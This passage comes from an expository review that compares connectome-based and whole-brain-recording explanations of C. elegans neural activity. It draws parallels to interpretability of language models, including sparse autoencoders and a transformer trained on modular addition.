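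Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, so that they could check whether autoencoders recovered them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can evidently reproduce activity well without finding the components that generated it. Someone who claims that a particular feature explains a model's answer should check whether a random direction would explain it just as well, when chosen from an equally large collection and with the rest of the autoencoder trained the same way.

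## A map of how signals travel in the living worm

The worm models described so far were built from the wiring diagram, with guessed or fitted values for the strengths and signs of its connections. Andrew Leifer's laboratory instead activated neurons in living worms one at a time and recorded which other neurons responded. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for most pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The team's simulation based on the wiring diagram predicted these responses poorly, which suggested that the wiring reveals little about how signals travel. But members of the same laboratory later fitted a simpler model to the same wiring, and it predicted the responses almost as well as the variability of the data allowed.

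### Activating one neuron at a time

Randi and colleagues used worms with three genetic additions: a protein that lets light activate a neuron, another that glows more brightly when calcium rises in an active neuron, and coloured markers that identify each neuron. They held each worm still and aimed a laser at a spot the size of a single neuron for up to half a second. Then they watched the rest of the head for 30 seconds before activating another neuron, usually chosen at random. They repeated this for up to 40 minutes in each of 113 worms.

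This gave them measurements for 23,433 pairs, counting neuron A's effect on neuron B separately from B's effect on A. That is 66% of the possible pairs among the head's 188 neurons. They measured some pairs once and others as many as 59 times.

A neuron's calcium level fluctuates even when no neuron is being stimulated, so Randi and colleagues compared each neuron's activity after a stimulation with its activity in recordings without stimulation. Across 23,433 comparisons, many apparent responses would occur by chance, so they set a threshold at which about 5% of the accepted pairs would be false positives. They judged 1,310 pairs, or 6%, to be functionally connected, and around 65 of these may be false positives.

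The other 94% of pairs may still be connected. Randi and colleagues used a separate test to find functionally non-connected pairs, in which the second neuron's activity stayed close to its unstimulated level after the first was stimulated. A large share of pairs passed neither test, often despite individual recordings that looked like clear responses.

Some results matched what biologists expected. For example, activating AVE excited AVA, and both neurons take part in backward crawling. Activating SAAD inhibited OLL, a sensory neuron that has the receptor LGC-47. This fits the proposal that SAA neurons inhibit RIM through the same receptor during a turn. Of the functional connections, 11% were inhibitory. The true share is probably higher, because a recording can show inhibition only in a neuron that was already active.

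The added genes made the worms sluggish. When free to move, they crawled at 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Their neurons may therefore signal somewhat differently too.

### What the wiring predicted

Neurons with a direct wired connection were more likely to be functionally connected than other pairs, and the chance fell as the shortest wired route between two neurons grew longer. But a large fraction of the directly wired pairs were functionally non-connected. Some neurons with no direct wiring between them were also functionally connected. The shortest wired route between two functionally connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps.

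A signal can take many routes through the network, so comparing the atlas with direct connections alone would not be a fair test of the connectome. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network and activated each simulated neuron in turn. They took connection strengths from contact counts in four connectomes and inferred the signs from the transmitter and receptor genes that each neuron expresses. They used values common in earlier worm models for timing and other properties.

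They then compared the voltage change that the simulation predicted for each neuron, Δ*V*, with the measured change in brightness, Δ*F*/*F*₀. Because the two have different units, they fitted one scaling factor *m* for all pairs:

Δ*F*/*F*₀ = *m* Δ*V*

They measured agreement with

*R*² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)²

Perfect predictions would score 1, and predicting the average response for every pair would score 0. The simulation scored below 0, which can happen when a model predicts no response in neurons that do respond. For example, if three neurons respond with strengths of 1, 2 and 3 and a model predicts 0 for all of them, *R*² is 1 − 14/2 = −6. Randi and colleagues measured large responses in pairs for which the simulation predicted almost none. Still, the pairs for which it predicted large responses tended to respond more strongly than the rest.

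Wrong signs could account for some of the disagreement. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD, for example, is equipped to inhibit AIY with glutamate, but activating AFD excites AIY because AFD also releases a neuropeptide. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strengths and signs to their measurements, allowing only connections in the wiring diagram. The agreement improved but was still poor.

### Signals outside the synapses

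The remaining disagreement might come from signals that do not use the wiring. Neurons release neuropeptides and some other transmitters, such as dopamine, from packets called dense-core vesicles. These substances can drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron that has the right receptor.

Randi and colleagues looked for such signals by repeating the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in *unc-31*, a gene neurons need to release the contents of dense-core vesicles. Ordinary synapses and gap junctions should still work in these mutants. A smaller proportion of neuron pairs was functionally connected in the mutants than in normal worms. The predictions from the wiring were still poor, but they fitted the mutants better than normal worms.

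The neuron RID is the clearest example. It has only a few weak outgoing connections, so the simulation predicted that activating it would have no effect on the sensory neurons URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, and the responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. All three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons depend on synapses with a single contact, which appear in only one of the four connectomes.

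Randi and colleagues then searched for other pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms and functionally non-connected in the mutants, and found 53, about 4% of the functional connections. Most of these pairs have a matching neuropeptide and receptor. One pair is the left and right AVD neurons, the first interneurons in the classic circuit for backing away from a touch. They have little or no wiring between them, but activating the right one excites the left one unless the worm has the mutation. The signals in these 53 pairs were about as fast as those in other functional connections, so neuropeptides do more than gradually adjust how excitable a neuron is.

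The search would have missed any pair that communicates through both synapses and neuropeptides, so probably more than 53 functional connections involve neuropeptides. But a pair could also have qualified if its signal crossed a synapse for part of the route and travelled by neuropeptide for the rest. Randi and colleagues acknowledged in the paper's earlier version (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*) that the 53 pairs may therefore still depend partly on the wiring.

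There is potential for much more signalling of this kind. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) presents a draft map of the possible connections, based on gene expression, anatomy and tests of which neuropeptides act on which receptors. Neurons in this map have, on average, more neuropeptide connections than synaptic ones, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. But a matching neuropeptide and receptor show only that one neuron could influence another. Like a synapse in the wiring diagram, such a connection may have little or no effect at a given time.

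### A model confined to the wiring

At this point, it was reasonable to think that the wiring diagram had failed because so many signals travel outside it. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, found that it could explain much more than the earlier simulation had suggested. They fitted a noisy linear model to recordings from the atlas. In its general form, such a model is

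**x**(*t* + 1) = *A* **x**(*t*) + *B* **u**(*t*) + **ε**(*t*)

Here **x**(*t*) lists the activity of every neuron at time *t*, **u**(*t*) indicates which neuron the laser is activating, *B* converts this into a change in activity, and **ε**(*t*) is random noise. *A*ᵢⱼ is the effect of neuron *j* on neuron *i* one step later. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow fixed it at zero unless the connectome has a synapse from *j* to *i*.

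Even so, the model can produce responses between neurons with no synapse between them. Suppose that neuron 1 connects to neuron 2 with a strength of 0.4, and neuron 2 connects to neuron 3 with a strength of 0.5. If we raise the activity of neuron 1 by 1, neuron 2 rises by 0.4 after one step and neuron 3 rises by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 after two. In general, the effect after two steps is

(*A*²)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *A*ᵢₖ *A*ₖⱼ

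which adds up every two-step route from *j* to *i*. Higher powers of *A* do the same for longer routes.

Indirect routes can also hide a direct connection. Suppose neuron 1 excites neuron 3 directly with a strength of 0.2, but neuron 2 now inhibits neuron 3 with a strength of −0.5. If neuron 1 stays active at 1, the total effect on neuron 3 is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0. An experimenter might well classify neurons 1 and 3 as functionally non-connected, even though a working synapse connects them.

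Some routes also lead back to the neuron where they started. Matthew Creamer gave The Transmitter the example of a neuron that activates a neighbour, which then silences the first neuron. In *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues (2026) took into account whether connections excite or inhibit, and identified negative feedback loops as one of the recurring patterns in the worm's wiring.

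Creamer, Leifer and Pillow tested their fitted model on worms they had not used for fitting. Its predictions matched the neurons' responses 92% as well as the responses in one group of worms matched those in another. For example, if the responses in the two groups had a correlation of 0.5, a model whose predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the second group would score 92%. The figure is therefore not the share of each worm's responses that the model predicted. The same stimulation produces different responses from trial to trial and from worm to worm, sometimes with the opposite sign, and no model of an average worm can predict that variation.

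The worm's wiring is so dense that any neuron can reach any other in at most four steps. Some route could therefore always account for a response, so merely containing one would not make a model very impressive. The comparison with shuffled wiring is more convincing. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow fitted models with the same number of connections in the wrong places, and these performed much worse than the model with the real wiring. The strengths and signs of the shuffled connections were also fitted to the recordings, so the advantage must have come from which neurons the real connectome joins.

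They also gave the model connections that are not in the connectome, but this did not improve its predictions. If a large share of signals travelled outside the wiring, at least some of these additions should have helped. Leifer concluded that "most signaling is happening along the wires," as he told The Transmitter.

This is compatible with the results for the 53 pairs in the mutant experiment, which make up such a small part of the atlas that a model could get all of them wrong and still score highly overall. Creamer also pointed out that neuropeptides may be very important for an individual connection, and that differences between worms may hide some of the neuropeptides' effects. More data might therefore reveal extra connections that do improve the predictions.

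The model could also predict the activity of held-out neurons from the activity of the others. Mi, Xu and colleagues had already found a similar benefit from the wiring in *Connectome-constrained latent variable models of whole-brain neural activity* (2022). Their model, which was of a different type and used other recordings, predicted the activity of held-out neurons significantly better with the connectome than without it. Both results agree with what Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found in simulated networks.

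### Why the two fits gave different results

Both groups kept the worm's wiring and adjusted its strengths and signs to fit much the same data, but one reported poor agreement and the other close agreement. They differed in how they fitted the numbers and in how they scored the result:

| | Randi and colleagues | Creamer, Leifer and Pillow |
|---|---|---|
| Model used for fitting | Linear, at steady state | Linear, changing over time |
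| Model used for predicting | Nonlinear simulation | The same linear model |
| Standard for a perfect score | The measured responses | How well the responses reproduce |

The earlier version of the atlas paper explains the first two rows in more detail. To simplify the fitting, Randi and colleagues assumed a linear network in a steady state, but they dropped this assumption when they compared the model with the measurements. Connection strengths that are right for a linear network can be wrong for a nonlinear one. For instance, in a simulation whose synapses saturate, doubling a neuron's activity may barely change its effect on the next neuron.

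The steady-state assumption also discards information about timing. A direct signal and an indirect one may have the same total effect, but the indirect one arrives later. A model of how activity changes over time can use this delay to distinguish the two routes.

Finally, the two scores are not on the same scale. Random variation in the measurements lowers *R*² even if a model predicts the average response correctly, whereas Creamer, Leifer and Pillow scored their model against the best result the data allowed. This difference exaggerates the contrast but cannot explain why shuffled wiring did so much worse than real wiring. The first fit therefore seems to have failed largely because of assumptions that Randi and colleagues added to the connectome. They had warned that wrong assumptions about timing and nonlinearity would contribute to the disagreement.

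Fitting the strengths was still essential. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose a similar strategy for the fruit fly. They would use the connectome to identify the routes between neurons, and experiments that disturb the neurons to estimate how strongly signals travel along those routes.

### Modules in the wiring and in the signals

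Researchers often make sense of a large network by dividing it into modules, which are groups of neurons with similar patterns of connections. *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether modules in the worm's wiring match modules in the way signals travel. It applied the same method to 3,250 wired connections and 1,151 functional connections among the 188 head neurons.

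The wiring split into 20 modules and the functional connections into six, which were not combinations of the 20. Dvali and colleagues compared the two groupings with the adjusted Rand score, which depends on how often both groupings place a pair of neurons in the same module or both place it in different modules. The score is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and here it was 0.105. It was even lower when they forced both networks into the same number of modules.

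The main exception was the pharynx, whose 20 neurons have only two wired connections to the rest of the nervous system. Almost all of these neurons also formed their own module in the functional network, but the pharynx had more functional connections with other modules than one would expect from its wiring. Neuropeptides may partly explain this, since one of the 53 pairs consists of M3L, a neuron in the pharynx, and URYVL, a neuron outside it.

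The two networks also had mostly different hubs, the neurons with the most connections. Only the left and right AVE neurons were hubs in both. A neuron with many outgoing connections could have a strong influence because it reaches many others, or a weak one because its effect on each is diluted.

Some of the mismatch may come from the measurements. A neuron's number of functional connections correlated at 0.71 with the number of times Randi and colleagues had observed it. Dvali and colleagues found that this could not account for the hubs, which had even more connections than their number of observations would predict. The left and right members of a neuron class usually have similar wiring and activity, but the left and right AVB neurons ended up in different functional modules. This could reflect a real asymmetry in the network. But AVB was also one of the neurons that Randi and colleagues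 found hard to detect, so their data on it may be less reliable.

The mismatch need not conflict with the success of Creamer, Leifer and Pillow's model. The modules in the wiring depend on direct connections, while functional connections include the effects of indirect ones, so the two sets of modules can differ even if every signal follows the wires. For instance, one functional module contains many of the sensory neurons that detect chemicals, along with AVA, AVD and AVE, which help the worm back up. In the wiring, these neurons belong to several modules. The functional module may correspond to a pathway from sensing to movement that passes through all of those wiring modules.

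This makes it hard to learn what a group of neurons does just by finding clusters in a wiring diagram. It is less of a problem for building an explanation from the bottom up by following signals from neuron to neuron, as Chalfie and colleagues did for touch.

### Whether the fitted model explains the responses

For each functional connection in the atlas, Randi and colleagues calculated a function that converts the first neuron's activity into the second's response. Together, these functions predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. But each function summarises the effect of all routes between the two neurons, so it can predict the response without showing which neurons carry the signal.

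Unlike the atlas, Creamer, Leifer and Pillow's model proposes routes for the signals. If activating one neuron excites another three steps away, a researcher can read from the model which neurons lie between them and how much each route contributes. In this respect, the model is much closer to an explanation. The proposed routes may still be wrong, because different connection strengths can produce the same responses (another case of degeneracy).

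The model might, for example, represent a neuropeptide signal as a wired one. Suppose neuron 1 acts on neuron 3 only through a neuropeptide, but a weak wired route also connects them through neuron 2. The model can't represent the neuropeptide, so it may fit neuron 3's response by strengthening the wired route. The recordings limit this error. If neuron 2 barely responds to neuron 1, the model has to give neuron 2 a very strong effect on neuron 3, which will produce wrong predictions whenever neuron 2 becomes active for another reason.

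Hannes Buelow of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, who was not involved in the research, told The Transmitter that the results show a causal link between wiring and signals, but that the source of that link remains hidden inside the model. He suggested testing a part of the network that biologists already understand fairly well, such as the sensory system. A direct test would silence neuron 2 in a living worm and activate neuron 1 again. If neuron 3 no longer responded, the proposed route would have much stronger support. Predicting responses in new worms is a weaker test, because those worms have the same neurons and received the same kind of stimulation.

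Even with the correct routes, a linear model with fixed strengths would miss some of what the worm can do, because it adds the effects of its inputs and no input can change the effect of another. Suppose that touch changes RIM's activity by 0.5 and turning changes it by −0.4. In the model, a touch adds 0.5 whether or not the worm is turning, so it cannot reproduce the way a turn blocks the touch signal.

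A fixed model also cannot represent learning or changes in the worm's internal state. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* argues that functional maps averaged over many trials help explain what groups of neurons generally do, but are not enough to explain how behaviour changes over seconds or minutes. The atlas and the model fitted to it describe average responses in worms that could not crawl. To explain behaviour, researchers would also need to know how these responses change as a worm moves and how they lead to its movements.

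## Whole-brain recordings: collective patterns and single neurons

Leifer's laboratory activated neurons one at a time for its atlas. Other researchers record most of the neurons in the worm's head at once and look for patterns in their activity. In paralysed worms, many of these neurons take part in a repeating cycle of activity whose stages match the order of a crawling worm's actions. A model that tracks little more than a worm's position in this cycle has predicted when the worm's next action would begin, which is probably the best evidence from the worm for top-down interpretation. In crawling worms, though, many neurons also have their own relationship to behaviour, and some of these relationships change within minutes.

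### A cycle of activity in paralysed worms

Kato, Kaplan and colleagues (2015), in *Global Brain Dynamics Embed the Motor Command Sequence of Caenorhabditis elegans*, paralysed five worms with a drug and recorded calcium levels in their head neurons for 18 minutes each. They detected 107 to 131 neurons per worm and could name most of the active ones.

To summarise the recordings, they used principal component analysis, which finds a few shared signals that account for as much of the variation as possible. Suppose that AVA and AVE always rise and fall together and AVB always does the opposite. A single signal *p* then describes all three neurons, with a weight of 1 for AVA and AVE and −1 for AVB. With three shared signals, the approximation for neuron *i* is

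*x*ᵢ(*t*) ≈ *w*ᵢ₁ *p*₁(*t*) + *w*ᵢ₂ *p*₂(*t*) + *w*ᵢ₃ *p*₃(*t*)

where *x*ᵢ is the rate at which the neuron's calcium signal is changing. Three signals accounted for 65% of the variance. (Each signal corresponds to a direction across many neurons, like most features in a language model, and the top-down approach to AI called representation engineering works with such directions.)

The first signal mostly reflected two opposed groups of neurons, with AVA, AVE, RIM and AIB in one and AVB and RIB in the other. Neurons that control the head, such as SMDV and RIV, contributed strongly to the second and third. When Kato and colleagues plotted the three signals against one another, the path looped and kept returning to the same places.

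The worms were paralysed, so the researchers recorded some of the same neurons in crawling worms to find out which action each part of the loop represented. RIM's calcium rose only during reversals, and in about 90% of them. SMDV became active at the end of a reversal if the worm then turned toward its belly side, but not if it turned toward its back. Results like these for single neurons let the researchers interpret the collective pattern, labelling the parts of the loop as forward crawling, slowing, reversing and turning to one side or the other. The paralysed worms went through these states in the same order as crawling worms do.

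They also silenced AVA, the command interneuron for backward crawling, using a genetic modification that makes it respond to histamine. Crawling worms stopped reversing altogether. But in paralysed worms the cycle was largely unchanged, though the reversal phase was shorter and activity in AVE and RIM was somewhat weaker.

This suggested that crawling worms without AVA might still be producing the command to reverse. In ordinary worms, 92.5% of turns followed a reversal. With AVA silenced, none did, but 32 of 47 turns followed a long pause or slowdown, during which RIM was active as if the worm were reversing. So AVA seems to pass the command to the motor neurons without being essential for generating it. Ablation alone would not have shown this, because a worm also stops reversing if it loses a neuron that generates the command.

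Changes in oxygen affected the cycle differently. Kato and colleagues switched the oxygen around the worms between 4% and 21% every 30 seconds. At 21%, which makes crawling worms reverse more often, the paralysed worms spent more time in the reversal part of the loop, but the loop's shape did not change.

Other researchers have also found this pattern. *Nested Neuronal Dynamics Orchestrate a Behavioral Hierarchy across Timescales* reports a very similar cycle in recordings that also covered motor neurons along the body and neurons in the tail. According to *An intrinsic neuronal manifold underlies brain-wide hierarchical organization of behavior*, a low-dimensional pattern corresponding to the main sequence of actions also dominates brain activity in freely behaving worms.

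### Predicting the next action in other worms

In *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands*, Brennan and Proekt (2019) used the same five recordings to build a model that would work for any worm. Only 15 neurons had been identified with certainty in all five, and combining them in a single principal component analysis revealed no meaningful structure.

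This was because most of these neurons behaved differently from worm to worm. During backward crawling, for example, the left RIM neuron had a consistent pattern of activity within each worm, but the pattern differed between worms. Averaging such patterns can destroy the information in them. Suppose a neuron is active only in the first half of each reversal in one worm and only in the second half in another. In either worm, we could use the neuron's activity to tell which half of a reversal the worm was in. But the average of the two is constant throughout the reversal, so we could not use it to tell the halves apart.

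Brennan and Proekt tested this by trying to recognise the start of backward crawling from a snapshot of neural activity. They succeeded using averages from other reversals in the same worm, even with only the 15 neurons, but did no better than chance using averages from the other four worms.

Their own model also starts from the activity of the 15 neurons, but it includes the recent past. A snapshot of a swinging pendulum does not show which way it is moving, while two snapshots taken in quick succession do. They described each moment by the neurons' activity and its rate of change, at that time and at five earlier times about four seconds apart, which gives 15 × 2 × 6 = 180 numbers. They then estimated the probability of moving from the state at moment *i* to the state at moment *j* as

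*M*ᵢⱼ ∝ exp(−‖**D**ᵢ₊₁ − **D**ⱼ‖² / 2*σ*²)

where **D** is the list of 180 numbers. The probability is high if moment *j* resembles what actually came right after moment *i*.

From these probabilities they extracted the main rotation, which gives each moment a phase, or position around a loop. For example, if a system always went from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, the three states would have phases of 0°, 120° and 240°. The worm's activity formed two loops that run close together in places, so the final model has only two variables, which loop the activity is on and its phase.

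These two variables generalised across worms. When Brennan and Proekt built the model from four worms, they could identify the fifth worm's motor command from its position on the loops 81% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the chance result above, which came from the narrower task of recognising when backward crawling starts.

They also tested the model on 11 worms from a later study, whose recordings shared only 8 to 13 of the 15 neurons. For each position on the loop during backward crawling, the model gave an expected time until the worm switched to the forward command. These predictions reached up to 30 seconds ahead and correlated with the observed times at 0.74. Predictions based only on how long worms usually spend backing up were significantly worse. The comparison used average times for each position, so it does not show that the model could time every switch.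 Where the loops run close together, chance played a large part in what the worm did next.

eLife's *Why a brain is more than the sum of its parts*, a summary of the study for general readers, suggests that it may therefore be possible to model the human brain without knowing what each of its neurons is doing. But this model did depend on single neurons, because Brennan and Proekt had to match named neurons across worms before they could combine the recordings. They also built models from one neuron at a time. Those based on either AVA neuron reproduced how long worms spend in each state about as well as the 15-neuron model did, and the left RIM neuron was about 75% as informative. ALA, which plays little part in crawling, was no use. Single neurons could therefore predict well when the model took account of their history. What failed was averaging snapshots of them across worms.

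### What each neuron encodes in a crawling worm

Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, recorded an average of 143 head neurons in each of 14 worms as they crawled and fed. For each neuron, they fitted a model that predicts its activity *n* from the worm's behaviour:

*n*(*t*) = *R*(*t*) [*c*_v *v*(*t*) + *c*_h *h*(*t*) + *c*_p *p*(*t*)] / (*s* + 1) + [*n*(*t* − 1) − *b*] *s*/(*s* + 1) + *b*

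Here *v* is velocity, *h* is how far the head is bent, *p* is the rate of feeding and *b* is the neuron's baseline. The factor *R* takes one value when the worm moves forward and another when it moves backward, so a neuron's activity can vary with speed in one direction but not in the other. The number *s* sets how strongly past behaviour affects activity. If *s* is 0, activity depends only on current behaviour, while if *s* is 9, nine-tenths of the neuron's deviation from baseline carries over from one time step to the next.

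In this study, a neuron "encodes" a behaviour if the behaviour helps to predict the neuron's activity. Of the neurons, 58.6% encoded at least one behaviour, and about a third of those encoded more than one. These results are unlikely to be artefacts, because the share encoding any behaviour fell to 2.7% when Atanas and colleagues paired neurons with another worm's behaviour, and was 2.1% in worms whose neurons contained a fluorescent protein that does not respond to calcium.

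The neurons varied widely in what they encoded. Some followed the worm's velocity over the last second and others over half a minute. RMDD was more active when the head bent toward the back during forward crawling and toward the belly during reversals. Three principal components accounted for only 42% of the variance, and it took 18 to reach 75%. The 42% may be lower than Kato and colleagues' figure partly because they analysed rates of change, but a crawling worm is also doing more than a paralysed one.

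Atanas and colleagues recorded another 40 worms with coloured markers that identify neurons, and obtained results for 78 of the 80 classes of neuron in the head. A neuron that encodes a behaviour may be responding to the movement rather than causing it, so they tested a few predictions. Activating the sensory neuron ASG, which encoded backward movement, made worms reverse, and silencing M4 and MC, two classes that encoded feeding, reduced feeding.

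Some neurons' encoding also changed over time. In the first 14 worms, about 31% of the neurons that encoded behaviour did so differently in the two halves of the recording, although the worms were undisturbed. To change the worms' state deliberately, Atanas and colleagues heated the surface around the head by 10°C for one second. The worms ate less and reversed more for minutes afterwards, and 35% of the neurons that encoded behaviour changed their encoding, compared with 24% in similar worms that were not heated, so much of the change happens without any obvious trigger.

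Such a change need not mean that the neuron itself works differently. Before the heat, MC, M3, M4 and AIN were active in bursts that coincided with feeding. Afterwards the bursts continued, but the worm did not feed. Two other neurons, MI and M1, had become more active, and Atanas and colleagues suggest they may suppress feeding. If so, MC's relationship to feeding changed because other neurons became more active, much as a touch fails to cause a reversal during a turn because other neurons inhibit RIM.

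Crawling worms were also harder to predict. From current neural activity, Atanas and colleagues could reconstruct a worm's velocity over at least the previous 20 seconds, but could not predict its future velocity. This is compatible with Brennan and Proekt's result, because they predicted the timing of a switch in paralysed worms and used a nonlinear model that included the neurons' history. But predictions 30 seconds ahead may not work for an animal that is moving and sensing the results of its movement.

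The best summary of a crawling worm's neural activity may be a weighted sum of a small set of neurons, rather than single neurons or principal components. *Reading the mind of the worm* reports that such a sum, over neurons spread throughout the head, predicted velocity and body curvature better than either. The set included AVA as well as neurons that biologists had not linked to crawling.

### Switching direction in a model of named neurons

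Neither Brennan and Proekt's model nor the encoding model shows how neurons cause one another's activity. Morrison and Young tried to explain the switching between forward and backward crawling by particular neurons and connections in their January 2025 preprint, *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*. They simulated 15 "core" neurons, of which five promote forward crawling, eight promote reversals, and two (the AVD pair) belong to neither group. Another 112 neurons supply input, and the model replays their activity from recordings by Atanas and colleagues.

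Each core neuron obeys

*τ* d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *f*(*x*ᵢ) + *d*ᵢ + *β* Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) + Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ max(0, *x*ⱼ)

*f*(*x*) = −2(*x* + 0.8)(*x* − 0.1)(*x* − 1)

The function *f* gives each neuron two stable levels of activity. At *x* = 0.5, *f* is 0.52, so activity rises toward 1. At *x* = 0, *f* is −0.16, so it falls toward −0.8. The *W* terms are gap junctions, which pull neurons together, and the *A* terms are chemical synapses, which act only when the sending neuron's activity is above zero. The numbers came from several places:

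| Part of the model | Source |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and relative gap-junction strengths | Connectome |
| Shape of *f* | Electrical recordings and typical calcium levels |
| Activity of the 112 input neurons | Recordings of crawling worms |
| Signs and strengths of synapses, biases *d*, overall gap-junction strength *β* | Fitted to 22 recordings |
| Speed *τ*, and a 1.4-fold boost to synaptic input | Adjusted to match recorded core neurons |

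With these inputs, the simulated neurons switched between the forward and reversal states at irregular times, as the recorded ones did. When Morrison and Young removed the synapses, the neurons in each group stayed in step but no longer switched clearly. When they removed the gap junctions instead, the neurons switched but fell out of step. Gap junctions may therefore partly explain why a few shared signals can describe so many neurons.

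*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, the version published that December, compared the model with experiments not used to fit it. Disconnecting RIB in the model cut the share of time spent going forward from 46% to 23% and raised the share spent paused from 13% to 44%. This fits experiments in which worms without RIB crawled more slowly. Disconnecting AIB lengthened the average forward run, as it does in living worms, but did not reproduce the drop in reversal frequency that another experiment had found.

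The model matched the atlas of signals less well. In the simulation, activating a forward neuron always inhibited the reversal neurons, while in living worms it excited some and inhibited others. Morrison and Young attribute the difference partly to signal routes through neurons outside the core, which their model omits. A simulated heat shock made reversals more common only while it lasted, whereas real worms reversed more often for minutes.

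The replayed inputs make it harder to say what causes the switching. In a real worm, the core neurons also affect the neurons that supply the input, but the model omits this feedback. Silencing RMED and two other input neurons in one simulation reduced the time spent going forward from 38% to 14%, which suggests that they promote forward crawling. But *Sensorimotor integration in Caenorhabditis elegans* lists the RME neurons among those that become active together with AVB. RMED's recorded activity may therefore reflect that the worm is already going forward, in which case the input contains some of the information that the model is supposed to produce. Activating RMED in a living worm would show whether it can cause a switch.

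The input neurons matter to some extent. *A stochastic neuronal model predicts random search behaviors at multiple spatial scales* reports that worms need at least nine classes of chemical-sensing neuron and twelve classes of interneuron to regulate the length of their forward runs normally. It also attributes much of the switching to randomness in and around the command neurons, so the inputs may not fully explain it.

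### How the two levels constrain each other

The collective cycle consists of the activity of neurons, so the two levels of description are compatible, but each helps us predict things that the other does not. When AVA is silenced, the worm stops reversing but the rest of the cycle continues. Someone who knew only the worm's position in the cycle would still expect it to reverse when RIM and its partners became active. Knowing what AVA does would correct that prediction, but would not be enough to predict that the rest of the cycle continues.

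The collective pattern also helps in judging models of neurons. Morrison and Young note that some earlier models settle into a regular rhythm, unlike the irregular switching in the recordings. Ruling out such models still leaves many possibilities. In Morrison and Young's model, RIM inhibits AVA, whereas predictions based on gene expression have it exciting AVA. They take the model's success despite such disagreements as a sign that switching is robust.

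A low-dimensional summary can leave out neurons that matter, because it keeps the patterns that account for most of the variance in a recording, and neurons that fluctuate little during the recording may still be able to affect behaviour. If nobody touches the worm, its touch receptors stay fairly quiet and contribute little to the main components, but activating them can make the worm reverse within seconds.

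Variation between worms is a more serious difficulty for bottom-up explanation. Brennan and Proekt suggest that evolution selects for behaviour, so individual neurons can differ as long as their collective activity works. If so, a detailed explanation of one worm might be wrong about another. But Atanas and colleagues found that many neurons, including AVA, encoded behaviour similarly in every worm, while others, such as OLQ and URB, varied. Even RIM, whose activity differed between paralysed worms, reliably became active during reversals in crawling ones, so its role may be consistent even though the exact shape of its activity is not.

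It is still unclear how far the cycle itself can be explained from the bottom up. Kato and colleagues silenced only AVA, and proposed silencing other neurons, singly and in combination. If silencing some small group stopped the cycle, researchers could look in that group for a circuit that generates it. If the cycle continued whichever small group was silenced, they would probably have to explain it by how large numbers of neurons interact.

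## Small trained networks whose every weight is known

With a small artificial network, researchers can't blame gaps in an explanation on missing measurements, as they often can with the worm. They have explained some of these networks very well, including a 512-neuron network that adds numbers. But they have argued for years about part of the explanation of that network, and their explanations of some much smaller networks based on the worm's wiring are weaker.

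### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 50, for example, wraps around to 37. The network had four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 227,000 weights, and it trained on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen. (Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.)

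Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats each number as an angle. It represents a number *a* by cos *wa* and sin *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The frequency *k* is how many times the angle goes around the circle as *a* runs through all 113 numbers. The network then combines the two numbers using the identities

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

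and gives each possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is correct.

On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, each hour is 30°. To add 10 and 5, we combine 300° and 150°:

cosine: (0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(0.5) = 0

sine: (−0.87)(−0.87) + (0.5)(0.5) ≈ 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which stands for 3. The answer 3 therefore scores 1, the answers 2 and 4 each score 0.87, and the answer 9 scores −1.

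With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The network solves this by using five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, this wrong answer totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation, removing frequencies from the network's output. The network performed substantially worse without any one of the five, but removing any other did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss (a measure of error) by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that each used a single frequency, which raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

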